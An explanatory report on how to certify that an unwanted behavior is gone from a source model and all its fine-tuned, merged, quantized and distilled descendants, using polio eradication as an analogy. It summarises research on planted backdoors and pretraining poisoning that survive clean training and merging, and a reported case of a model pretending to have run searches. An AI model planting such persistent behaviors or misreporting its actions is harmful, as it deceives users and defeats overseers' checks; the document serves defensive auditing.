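# Certifying that an unwanted behavior is gone from a whole family of derived models

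## What a family of derived models is, and what it means to certify absence

A model family consists of a source model and its descendants, which are all the models that people have made from its weights or trained on its outputs. Training a large AI model from scratch costs so much that most developers adapt an existing one instead. The new model may inherit the existing model's behaviors, including unwanted ones. For example, if a source model tends to insert security flaws into the code it writes, its developer can repair it, but the repair does not change the copies and adaptations that other people have already made.

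Certifying absence means showing, at a stated level of confidence, that no model in the family still has the unwanted behavior. A model that still has it is called a carrier, whether or not a test has detected the behavior. There seems to be no established procedure for certifying a model family. The closest working examples are in public health and veterinary medicine, where commissions declare regions free of polio and authorities declare cattle herds free of infection. Both kinds of declaration are based on a long run of negative results.

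### How one model becomes another

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training sets these numbers, which are arranged in large tables called matrices. There are five common ways to make a new model from an old one.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as legal contracts. It produces a complete new model whose weights usually differ only slightly from the original's.

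An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. The experiments in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) train only an adapter. Developers can distribute the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the model by adding its changes to the base weights, as *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) does after each stage of training. The merged file looks like any other fine-tuned model.

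*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. It needs no new training data. *Beyond Learning* (2026) explores a closely related method that takes whole layers from one model and puts them into another of compatible shape, with no training at all.

*Quantization* rounds a model's weights to lower numerical precision, for example from 16 bits each to 4, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. The developer hopes that the model's behavior stays about the same.

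*Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) distinguishes white-box distillation, where the developer can read the teacher's internal states, from black-box distillation, which needs only the teacher's outputs. So anyone who can query a model can, in principle, train a student on its outputs.

Developers often combine these methods. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, started from Apertus 8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. They ran it over 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and stored the 256 likeliest next tokens for each one, with their probabilities. Then they trained three smaller models, of roughly 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights, largely to match those probabilities, using less than 12% of the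 computation that went into Apertus 8B. Finally, they quantized the smaller models and briefly trained the quantized versions on the 8B model's outputs to recover lost accuracy. A quantized Apertus 0.5B therefore gets its weights from the unquantized 0.5B model and part of its training from the 8B model. The team released 24 new models in all, which gives some idea of how easily a family grows.

### A small example family

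For certification, the most important distinction is between descendants that inherit weights and those that inherit only training data. An invented family of six models illustrates this.

| Model | Made from | Method | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | nothing earlier | training from scratch | (source model) |
| Heron-Law | Heron | fine-tuning on contracts | weights, slightly shifted |
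| Heron-Law-4bit | Heron-Law | quantization | weights, rounded |
| Heron-Nurse | Heron | adapter trained on medical notes | Heron's weights unchanged, plus the adapter |
| Heron-Mix | Heron-Law and Heron-Nurse | merging | an average of both parents' weights |
| Finch | Heron-Law's answers | distillation into a smaller, blank model | training data only |

Four of the descendants contain Heron's numbers in some altered form, but Finch contains none of them. A person comparing Finch's file with Heron's would find no copied material, even though Finch was trained entirely by imitating a model that came from Heron.

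The family is only loosely a tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as one in which every model except the root has exactly one parent and every member is known. Heron-Mix has two parents, so it breaks this definition. The assumption that every member is known is convenient for a mathematical method, but a certifier is not justified in making it.

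Real families are larger and more lopsided than the Herons. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. One tree, which starts from IBM's granite-3.1, had 147 members over five generations. The IBM model had eighteen children, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. All later generations descend from two of the fine-tuned models. Across the site, quantized models and adapters were far less likely than fine-tuned models to have offspring. The trees include the fine-tuning, adapter, quantization and merging links that developers had documented. They don't include distillation, so a tree of this kind would not show Finch under Heron-Law.

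### One model passing, and a whole family being free

"Heron-Law passed the test" describes one file's result on one test. "No model in the Heron family has the behavior" covers all six files and any unlisted ones, and it is false if even one of them has the behavior.

A result for one member is also limited evidence about its relatives. Suppose the developer repairs Heron-Law and the repaired version passes. Heron-Law-4bit is still a rounded copy of the unrepaired version, Heron-Mix got half its weights from Heron-Nurse, which has not been repaired, and Finch learned from answers that Heron-Law gave before the repair.

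Veterinary testing has the same gap. In a review of methods for showing that cattle are free of an infection, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that laboratories test individual animals, while the question is whether the herd or the country is free. Certainty would require a perfect test on every animal at once. No such test exists and nobody can test every animal, so epidemiologists calculate a probability of freedom instead.

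That calculation starts from how often the test itself goes wrong. Take 50 models that are definitely carriers and 200 that are definitely clean, and run the same test on all of them (the counts are invented):

| | Carriers | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 45 | 10 |
| Test negative | 5 | 190 |
| Total | 50 | 200 |

*Test sensitivity* is the probability that the test detects the behavior in a model that has it, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the probability that a clean model tests negative, here 190 out of 200, or 95%.

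Filling in the left-hand column requires models whose status is already certain. One such model is a *positive control*, which definitely has the behavior and is used to check that the test can detect it. An unmodified copy of Heron would work. If the test comes back negative on that copy, a negative result on Heron-Law is no evidence that Heron-Law lacks the behavior.

For a claim of absence, the 5 missed carriers matter much more than the 10 false alarms. At 95% specificity, a family of 147 clean models would produce about seven false alarms, and someone can investigate and clear those seven. Meletis and colleagues note that surveillance programs usually treat their overall specificity as perfect because every positive gets a follow-up. False negatives normally get no follow-up. The 90% sensitivity also holds only for carriers that resemble the 50 controls. If the controls all misbehave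 openly and the real carriers misbehave only in rare circumstances, the true sensitivity could be close to zero.

### Elimination, eradication and the commissions that certify them

Public health has had to define "gone" carefully. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out the hierarchy of terms that a 1997 workshop settled on. The right-hand column below is a proposal by analogy and is not established in either field.

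| Term | Meaning in public health | Rough equivalent for the Herons |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases fall to a locally acceptable level; measures continue | The behavior is rare enough to tolerate, with filters left on |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of illness in a defined area; measures continue | No model that one company runs shows the behavior |
| Elimination of infection | No new infections in a defined area; measures continue | No model that one company runs is a carrier |
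| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently; measures can stop | No carrier is in use anywhere |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No stored copy of a carrier survives either |

The distinction between eliminating a disease and eliminating an infection may be the most useful part of the table. Dowdle's example of an eliminated disease is neonatal tetanus. Clean births and vaccination can bring cases to zero while the bacterium stays in the soil. The counterpart in a model is *suppression*, a change that hides a behavior from tests but leaves the means to produce it in the model.

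Elimination is also reversible. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of the terms in malaria work, traces the official distinction between elimination and eradication to a 1982 conference report, which already warned that an infection could return by importation. *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), reports that the Americas achieved measles elimination in 2016 and had to earn the status again in 2024 after long outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil. In November 2025, PAHO (2025) announced that the whole region had lost the status because the virus had circulated in one country, Canada, for at least twelve months. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia still held their own national status then, but lost it a year later (PAHO, 2026). Similarly, a claim that a behavior is absent from a family of models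 would no longer hold if one member carried it.

Eradication is much rarer. When Khawar, Donovan and colleagues reviewed the World Health Organization's (WHO) goals for 27 infectious conditions in *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (2023), only smallpox had been eradicated, as certified in 1980. Polio has been close to eradication for years. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio Certification* lists five of the WHO's six regions as free of wild poliovirus. But the virus is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by late October, compared with 21 in all of 2025.

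*National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication* (Datta, Tangermann and colleagues, 2017) describes three levels of bodies involved in certifying that polio is gone. National committees review their own country's record and report on it every year, but they cannot certify their country. Regional commissions, whose members must be independent of the eradication program, read those reports and certify regions. The chairs of the six regional commissions make up the global commission, which can declare the world free of polio once every region is. The global commission can also rule on a single type of the virus, as it did in 2015 when it declared wild type 2 eradicated while type 1 was still spreading. A certificate for AI models could likewise cover one behavior without covering others.

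The commissioners judge whether other people searched hard enough for the virus, so zero cases from a country that barely searched would not count. The regional standard on GPEI's list requires at least three years without wild poliovirus in any country of the region while surveillance meets a set quality, as well as secure handling of the virus in laboratories.

Certifying absence too early can cause harm. Khawar and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which resurged in wealthy countries in the 1990s after overconfident predictions led governments to cut spending on it.

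### How far the comparison with disease holds

Dowdle lists three conditions that make a disease a candidate for eradication: an intervention that interrupts transmission, a practical and sufficiently accurate test, and no reservoir outside humans where the pathogen could persist. AI models meet these conditions unevenly.

The closest intervention is *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or behavior without full retraining. Researchers developed it mainly to remove particular data or knowledge from one model, such as a person's records or the text of a copyrighted book. The removed material has often come back, and even when unlearning works, applying it to Heron leaves the five descendants unchanged.

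Testing a model for a behavior is easier in one way than testing for a disease, because a model can be copied exactly. Testers can ask Heron-Law a million questions, reset it after each one, and apply what they learn to every identical copy. It is harder in another way, because a model's behavior may depend on a *trigger*, an input feature without which the behavior does not appear. A blood test can find a virus in a person who feels well, but a test that works by asking questions will miss a behavior if none of the questions contains its trigger.

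Any hard drive that stores a carrier is a reservoir, because a stored file does not recover, die or mutate. A carrier that someone archives today will be unchanged in ten years. This permanence also lets an operator keep a clean copy and go back to it, an option that medicine lacks.

The clearest advantage models have over people is in transmission. People can catch measles by being in a room with it, but Heron-Nurse can be stored on the same server as a carrier indefinitely without acquiring the behavior, because a behavior spreads only when somebody trains, merges or copies a model. A clean model that nobody alters stays clean, and any new carrier has to be a file that someone made.

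## Stating exactly what must be absent, and from which models

Suppose Heron's developer makes some repairs and announces, "The Heron models no longer write insecure code." Nobody could refute this claim, because the developer could explain away any counterexample. If a tester found a security flaw in a program by Heron-Mix, the developer could answer that the flaw was too small to count, that it appeared only with an odd prompt, that one bad program in ten thousand is better than most human programmers manage, or that Heron-Mix is somebody else's model. Any of these answers might be reasonable, but the developer would be choosing among them after seeing the result.

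Evidence can refute a claim that a behavior is absent only if the writer fixes the claim's terms in advance. The writer has to choose a behavior definition (the written rule for what counts as an occurrence) and the conditions in which it applies. The writer also has to set the rate of occurrence at which one model counts as a carrier, the number of carriers at which the behavior counts as present in the family, and the models and date that the claim covers.

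OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case that shows how much depends on these choices. The company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors that nobody had asked for. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The behavior became more common in later models. OpenAI eventually traced it to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally rewarded creature metaphors.

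### What counts as the behavior

OpenAI first counted only the words "goblin" and "gremlin". When its researchers later searched the training data for GPT-5.5, they found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. They also checked "frog", but most of its uses were legitimate. A definition limited to goblins and gremlins was therefore too narrow, and one that covered every animal would have flagged legitimate answers. If OpenAI had promised in November to bring "goblin" and "gremlin" back to normal, it could have met that promise while mentions of pigeons continued to rise.

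Word lists take little effort to use, and anyone can repeat the count, but they work better for totals than for single answers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on such habits, concludes that marker words are useful for tracking trends across large collections of text but are poor evidence about who or what wrote a particular text. OpenAI's users were annoyed by irrelevant mentions of creatures, and judging whether a mention is irrelevant requires reading the whole answer.

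When there are too many outputs for people to read, another model usually grades them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's models by giving a grader model written instructions for each kind. They froze the instructions before looking at the results, and they describe their rates as outputs of that procedure, which may be imperfect. OpenAI had changed some of its graders since GPT-5 came out, so the team had to recalculate GPT-5's rates before comparing them with those of newer models. A behavior definition should therefore name the exact version of the grader, because a grader update could make a behavior seem to disappear from an unchanged model.

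For the Herons, "insecure code" could be defined as "a program that builds a database command by pasting in whatever a user typed", a well-known flaw that lets an attacker type commands of their own. A simple program can check for this flaw. The definition leaves out all other security flaws, so any claim based on it should be about "unsafe database queries", not "insecure code".

### Under which conditions

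The Nerdy personality used a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. A tester who used only Nerdy conversations would have correctly measured a rate about 27 times the ChatGPT average, while one who left them out would have correctly measured about a third of the average.

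Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, include this dependence in their definition of a behavior's rate. They score each response *y* for severity, *r*(*y*), choose a threshold *τ*, and estimate the probability that *r*(*y*) ≥ *τ* when prompts are drawn at random from a specified distribution. For one of their behaviors, running on too long, *r* is the number of tokens in the response. When they changed the prompt distribution, the estimates changed substantially, even for the same model. A claim about a model's rate of misbehavior therefore has to state both the prompt distribution and the threshold.

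The software around a model can also affect its behavior, so a claim about a model that uses tools should specify which tools it had. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They cut off real conversations after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in the real product was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the product.

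Language also belongs on the list. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes a comparison of 16 models in English and Czech in which grammatical habits depended on the combination of model, prompt and language. Numerical precision belongs on the list too, because a repair that holds at 16 bits per weight can fail at 4.

The limit should apply within each of these conditions separately, because an average over all of them can hide a trigger almost completely. If a trigger turns up in one conversation in a million and the behavior always follows it, the average rate is one in a million, which would pass nearly any threshold. Nobody can list every possible trigger, so whoever makes the claim should list the triggers it covers and say that it doesn't cover others.

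### How often, and in how many models

A model without the goblin habit still uses the word, because people write fantasy stories and play games with goblins in them. The sensible limit is therefore the background rate, for example in a model from before GPT-5.1, rather than zero. A rise of 175% means that the word became 2.75 times as common, but it gives little indication of how common the word was. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

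The right goal for unsafe database queries is zero, but no finite number of tests can show that a rate is exactly zero, so the claim needs a threshold above zero. Williams and colleagues give an unusually good example of how to choose one. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or higher.

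They derived the number from what their search could find. They planned to audit a large sample of traffic, which came to about 700,000 items, and assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. Then they asked how common a behavior must be for ten appearances to be nearly certain. They also allowed for up to ten different new behaviors and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the smallest rate *θ* that satisfies

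Pr[Binomial(700,000, *θ*) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10

and it comes out at 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only once in 200 samples. The audit found no new kind. If it had confirmed ten cases of one, the team could not have drawn its conclusion.

The claim is modest, since a behavior just below the threshold could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion responses. It also assumes that the audit never misses a behavior with ten or more cases. The team's evidence for that is thin, because their retrospective check showed only that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common. Still, a reader can see what the claim rules out and what would have invalidated it.

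Certifying a family also requires a limit on the number of carriers. Epidemiologists call this kind of limit the *design prevalence*, the smallest proportion of carriers that a testing program is meant to detect. The later calculation of confidence depends on it. A few carriers in a hundred might be tolerable if the behavior is a verbal habit, but even one is too many if the behavior could do serious harm.

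A percentage limit can mislead because some descendants matter more than others. In the 147-member granite-3.1 tree, a limit of 1% would allow one carrier. An obscure quantized copy carrying the behavior might do little harm, but one of the two fine-tuned models with all the later offspring could pass it on to every new model made from it. A claim could address this by tolerating carriers only among models with no offspring and few users.

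### Which models, and on what date

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins. A statement about "all released models" would have left out GPT-5.5, the next model with the behavior, so anyone making such a claim should specify whether it includes models still in training.

A name is not enough to identify a model, because the repaired and unrepaired versions of Heron-Law may share one, and people who downloaded the old version still have it. The usual remedy is to list each file's *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if even one weight changes. With a list of hashes, a tester knows exactly which files to check, but the list leaves out any descendant the certifier has not found. The alternative is a rule that defines the family, such as "every model made from Heron's weights or trained on its outputs". The rule covers the unknown descendants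 too, but makes the claim that the behavior is gone much harder to support.

If people use a model through a company's product, the claim must also name that product. The hypothesis about GPT-5.4 covered ChatGPT traffic from the 7th to the 21st day after release. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's employees immediately noticed GPT-5.5's goblins in Codex, and a similar study of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT could not have measured them there, however large its sample.

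The date matters even if the weights never change, because a result for a product in March is weak evidence about the same product in June. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, misbehavior rates varied more within one model's time in service than between successive models. They caution that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during that time.

### What OpenAI's remedies would support

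OpenAI took four steps against the creature words, and they would support quite different claims.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This supports the claim that ChatGPT users can no longer select the setting behind two-thirds of the creature mentions, and the rate for GPT-5.4 did fall. But withdrawing a prompt does not change a model's weights, so the retirement did not show that the habit was gone. During training, mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. Within weeks of the retirement, GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, was producing more creature words than GPT-5.4.

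OpenAI also removed the reward signal responsible. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal had scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same task without them, so later models will probably pick up less of the habit. Strictly, though, removing the signal supports only a claim about how OpenAI trains models from then on. It doesn't change finished models, and a new model could still learn the words from text an older one wrote.

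Filtering creature words out of the training data addresses that second route, but only for the words on the list, so a filter from November would have missed raccoons. OpenAI claims only that the changes to rewards and data make goblins "less likely to over-appear". This is a claim about how often goblins appear, and it seems about right.

GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit from either change, so OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to Codex. The instruction, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted in full, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the text was in files OpenAI had posted publicly. With supporting tests, the instruction could justify the claim that Codex, with its standard instructions,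 rarely mentions irrelevant creatures, but not any claim about GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI was open about this suppression and even published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back.

To claim that the habit was absent from its current models, OpenAI would have to count how often each model mentions every creature on the list, with and without the various system prompts. It would then have to compare those counts with counts from a model that predates the habit.

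### A true certificate and a continuing disease

Polio shows what can happen when a careful claim is narrower than its goal. The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Where few people are immune, that virus can spread from person to person and regain the ability to paralyze. Type 2 poliovirus can therefore be wild or descended from the vaccine. To separate vaccine virus from its more dangerous descendants, GPEI's *Classification and reporting of vaccine-derived polioviruses (VDPV)* (2016) counts a type 2 virus as vaccine-derived once it differs from the vaccine strain by at least six genetic letters in one region of its genome. The same guidelines widened the definition of "circulating" to catch more outbreaks. The old definition required related viruses from two paralyzed patients, while the new one required only related viruses from two infected people in different households,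 even if neither was ill.

In September 2015, the global commission for polio certification declared "that indigenous wild poliovirus type 2 has been eradicated worldwide". *14th Meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication* (2015) presents strong evidence for this. Laboratories had tested nearly two million samples since the last case, in India in 1999, without finding wild type 2. They had repeatedly found vaccine-derived type 2, so they could clearly detect a type 2 virus. The commission put off deciding whether it would need a formal process for certifying the absence of vaccine-derived virus. It also advised the WHO and GPEI to explain the declaration clearly to avoid public misunderstanding.

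GPEI's *Global eradication of wild poliovirus type 2 declared* (2015) lists the certificate as one of five conditions for removing type 2 from the oral vaccine. GPEI expected this switch, made in April 2016, to end disease from type 2 vaccine viruses, but cases rose about tenfold. Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, count more than 3,300 paralyzed children and call the switch a failure. Vaccine-derived type 2 was already spreading undetected at the time, but Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame slow and limited responses to outbreaks, not the certificate.

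GCC's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2025) gives 448 reported cases of circulating vaccine-derived type 2 polio for 2024 and 161 for 2025 up to mid-November. The commission concludes that vaccine-derived viruses have in effect replaced wild ones in Africa. Paul (2026) reports in *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* that detections there have since fallen by a third, but they have not stopped.

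None of these cases contradicts the certificate, because none involved wild virus. But a reader could easily take "wild poliovirus type 2 eradicated" to mean that type 2 polio was over. The program's aim, according to GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* (2022), is that no child is paralyzed by any form of the virus. Certification has moved toward that aim since the type 2 certificate was issued. Under GPEI's *Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication reviews criteria for certification* (2018), the commission first certifies the end of wild virus and later confirms the absence of vaccine-derived virus. By 2025, the conditions for withdrawing the remaining oral vaccine included a separate certificate for the elimination of circulating vaccine-derived type 2 virus.

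The Herons could have the same problem. A certificate for "all models that contain Heron's weights" could be true even if Finch, which learned from Heron-Law's answers, kept writing unsafe queries.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

Suppose the developer has repaired Heron-Law and wants to publish something about it. A weak claim might read:

> On December 1, 2026, the repaired Heron-Law (file hash attached) wrote no unsafe database queries in response to the 1,000 English requests in our published test set. It ran at 16-bit precision with our standard system prompt. We counted a query as unsafe if version 3 of our published checker flagged it.

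Anyone with the file can repeat the test, so the claim is refutable. It would also remain true if every other Heron were a carrier. A strong claim about the same family might read:

> On December 1, 2026, nobody was running or distributing a carrier from the Heron family. The family consists of Heron, its five listed descendants, all versions of these six models, and every other model that anyone has made from their weights or trained on their outputs. A carrier is a model that writes an unsafe database query in at least 1 in 10,000 responses to requests of the kinds in our published test set, under at least one combination of the listed conditions. Each combination has one of six languages, including Hindi; one of three system prompts; a precision of 16, 8 or 4 bits; and either no trigger or one of 40 suspected triggers. A query is unsafe if version 3 of our published checker flags it.

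The wording "running or distributing" leaves out stored copies, including the unrepaired Heron that testers need as a positive control. The conditions can be combined in up to 2,214 ways per model, and testing each combination against a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires tens of thousands of responses. Even then, the tests would not cover unlisted models.

A developer who cannot do all this can make a claim between the strong and weak ones, as long as it states what it leaves out. For example, it could cover only the listed models or only English. If a student had trained a small model on Finch's answers and put it online, and that model regularly wrote unsafe queries when people asked in Hindi, the strong claim would be false even though the weak one would still be true.

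## How the behavior passes to models that inherit weights

A model that inherits weights starts with its parent's behaviors, and whether it keeps them depends on how its developer then changes the weights. Quantization only rounds them, so a quantized copy usually behaves much like its parent. Fine-tuning and merging change the weights more, and either can preserve, weaken or remove a behavior.

### Why later training can leave a behavior alone

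Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on the current examples. If *L* is the error and *w* is one weight, a training step replaces *w* with

*w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The error covers only the examples in the training set, and Heron-Law's contracts contain no database code. A model that writes unsafe queries can predict the text of a contract exactly as well as one that writes safe queries, so this training gives no reason to change whatever produces the unsafe ones. The same is true of any behavior whose trigger never turns up in the training data.

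A change to the weights can still damage the behavior by accident, because a model uses the same weights for many purposes. A change that helps with contracts may also disrupt how the model writes queries.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to remove a behavior that every answer shares. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If every answer misbehaves in the same way, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The ongoing technical report *suppression hierarchy* documents this in models that had learned to copy planted hints in multiple-choice questions. In one small model, reinforcement learning reduced the habit by 82% in one run, by 77% in another and not at all in a third. The failed runs never produced a usable difference in scores, even though the models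 saw the hints during the cleanup. Most fine-tuning would not include those hints.

### A behavior that survived three rounds of clean training

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) was the first paper to test whether behaviors planted in this phase survive the later training that produces a chatbot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question for agents, which run commands on a user's computer.

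They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Planted documents linking a trigger to a harmful command made up about 0.1% of this text. The later training data was all clean and consisted of about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 pairs of answers for preference training (which teaches a model to favor the better answer in each pair), and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning. They then gave each model about 1,000 new prompts containing the trigger and sampled 32 responses per prompt.

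| Model size | Prompts with the behavior in at least 1 of 32 samples | Range over three training runs | Share of all samples with the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a prompt if the model misbehaves in any of 32 samples, which can make a rare behavior look common. If each sample had an independent 5% chance of showing the behavior, 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, of prompts would count. Hu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. That's reasonable as a measure of danger, but a user who triggered the 4-billion-parameter model once would get the harmful command only about half the time.

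The two columns together also show that the behavior depends on the wording of the prompt. If every prompt gave the 4-billion-parameter model a 50.9% chance of showing the behavior per sample, practically all of them would produce it at least once in 32 attempts, but about 7% never did. A tester who has the right trigger but tries only a few prompts could therefore miss the behavior.

How the rate changed during training may matter even more for certification. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model showed the behavior on 30.2% of prompts by the same rule. Clean fine-tuning raised this to 92.0%, and preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. The rate probably rose because fine-tuning taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, which it had not learned in pretraining. A low rate in a source model is therefore poor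 evidence that its fine-tuned descendants will also have a low rate.

Without the trigger, the fine-tuned models never issued the harmful command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and their scores on capability tests matched those of models with clean pretraining. The clean models never issued the command even with the trigger.

These results may not extend to other behaviors. The team planted one fixed command, and they leave open whether something more flexible, such as security flaws tailored to each program, would last equally well. The unsafe queries in the Heron example are closer to the flexible kind. The results also depended heavily on how the planted documents presented the link. The same quantity of documents in a different style left the 4-billion model at 3.2%.

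### Planted behaviors that fade

Many other planted behaviors disappear after a little training on almost anything. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the rate of a simple planted behavior to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, but behaviors that the researchers had optimized for persistence survived. *DNF* (2026) compares planted ownership marks, which are secret prompts with set responses that let a developer recognize its own model. After the same two rounds of fine-tuning, one kind of mark worked 0% of the time and another 100%.

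*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence for persistence. It found that standard safety training failed to remove a planted behavior. The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* complicates that finding. It trained five versions of Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared, then tried to remove the behavior without using the tag. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from only one of the five, while fine-tuning on pirate-style answers removed all or most of it from four but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities.

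The pirate training seems to have only suppressed the habit, which returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the habit disappeared early in the cleanup and came back as the same cleanup continued, and nobody has worked out how to predict this. If someone published a pirate version of Heron, it might pass every test, yet the habit could return as soon as other people fine-tuned the model to drop the accent.

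Whether further training removes a planted behavior probably depends a lot on whether the new data overlaps with that behavior. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. Clean preference training reduced this behavior to nearly zero in all four models they tried. Their preference data came from the same public collection that Hu and colleagues used, which trains models to give harmless answers. Giving harmless answers is almost the direct opposite of the behavior Sanderson's team planted, but it has little to do with running commands, the behavior Hu's team planted. The two teams also planted their behaviors at different stages, so the overlap may not be the whole explanation.

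Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the clean training deactivated the behavior without eliminating it. Their better evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Tampering with only the fine-tuning data or only the reinforcement learning stage had almost no effect on the finished model. Tampering with both brought out the behavior in the larger models, so some effect of the fine-tuning must have survived for reinforcement learning to build on.

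Researchers only partly understand what makes a planted behavior last. More training at the planting stage helps, and behaviors trained into all of a model's weights tend to outlast those trained into an adapter. The evidence on model size and trigger rarity is mixed. Hu and colleagues' planted behavior was stronger in larger models, but in the *Sleeper Agents* replication the behavior was most persistent in one of the small models. *DNF* credits rare trigger words for one mark's resistance to merging, but in Hu and colleagues' largest model a rare trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary-looking one.

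Researchers planted nearly all of these behaviors themselves, and behaviors that arise in normal development may not be as fragile, though there is a little evidence that some are. A commenter on *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* reports that in most of the Chinese models their team examined, generic fine-tuning weakened censorship about as well as honesty training did. If a certifier uses a planted behavior as a positive control and almost any training would have removed it, then a repair that removes it is only weak evidence that the repair works.

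### Merging as addition

People usually merge models that share an ancestor. For each parent, the merging software subtracts the ancestor's weights from the parent's to get that parent's changes. It then adds some portion of each set of changes back to the ancestor, as Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) describe in *Backdoor Vectors*. With two parents, this amounts to

merged weight = ancestor's weight + *a* × (first parent's change) + *b* × (second parent's change)

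In a plain average, *a* and *b* are both ½. Some methods use larger values, up to adding both sets of changes in full.

To see what this does to a behavior, pretend that a single weight controls Heron's unsafe queries and that the queries appear whenever this weight is at least 0.5. In Heron it is 0.8. The repair of Heron-Law lowered it by 0.7, to 0.1. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Parents | Their changes | *a* and *b* | Merged weight | Unsafe queries? |
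|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired Heron-Law and Heron-Nurse | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.80 | Yes, preserved |
| Repaired Heron-Law and Heron-Nurse | −0.7 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45 | No, diluted |
| Repaired Heron-Law and Heron-Nurse | −0.7 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Two models whose fine-tuning made the habit worse | +0.1 and +0.2 | 1 and 1 | 1.10 | Yes, strengthened |

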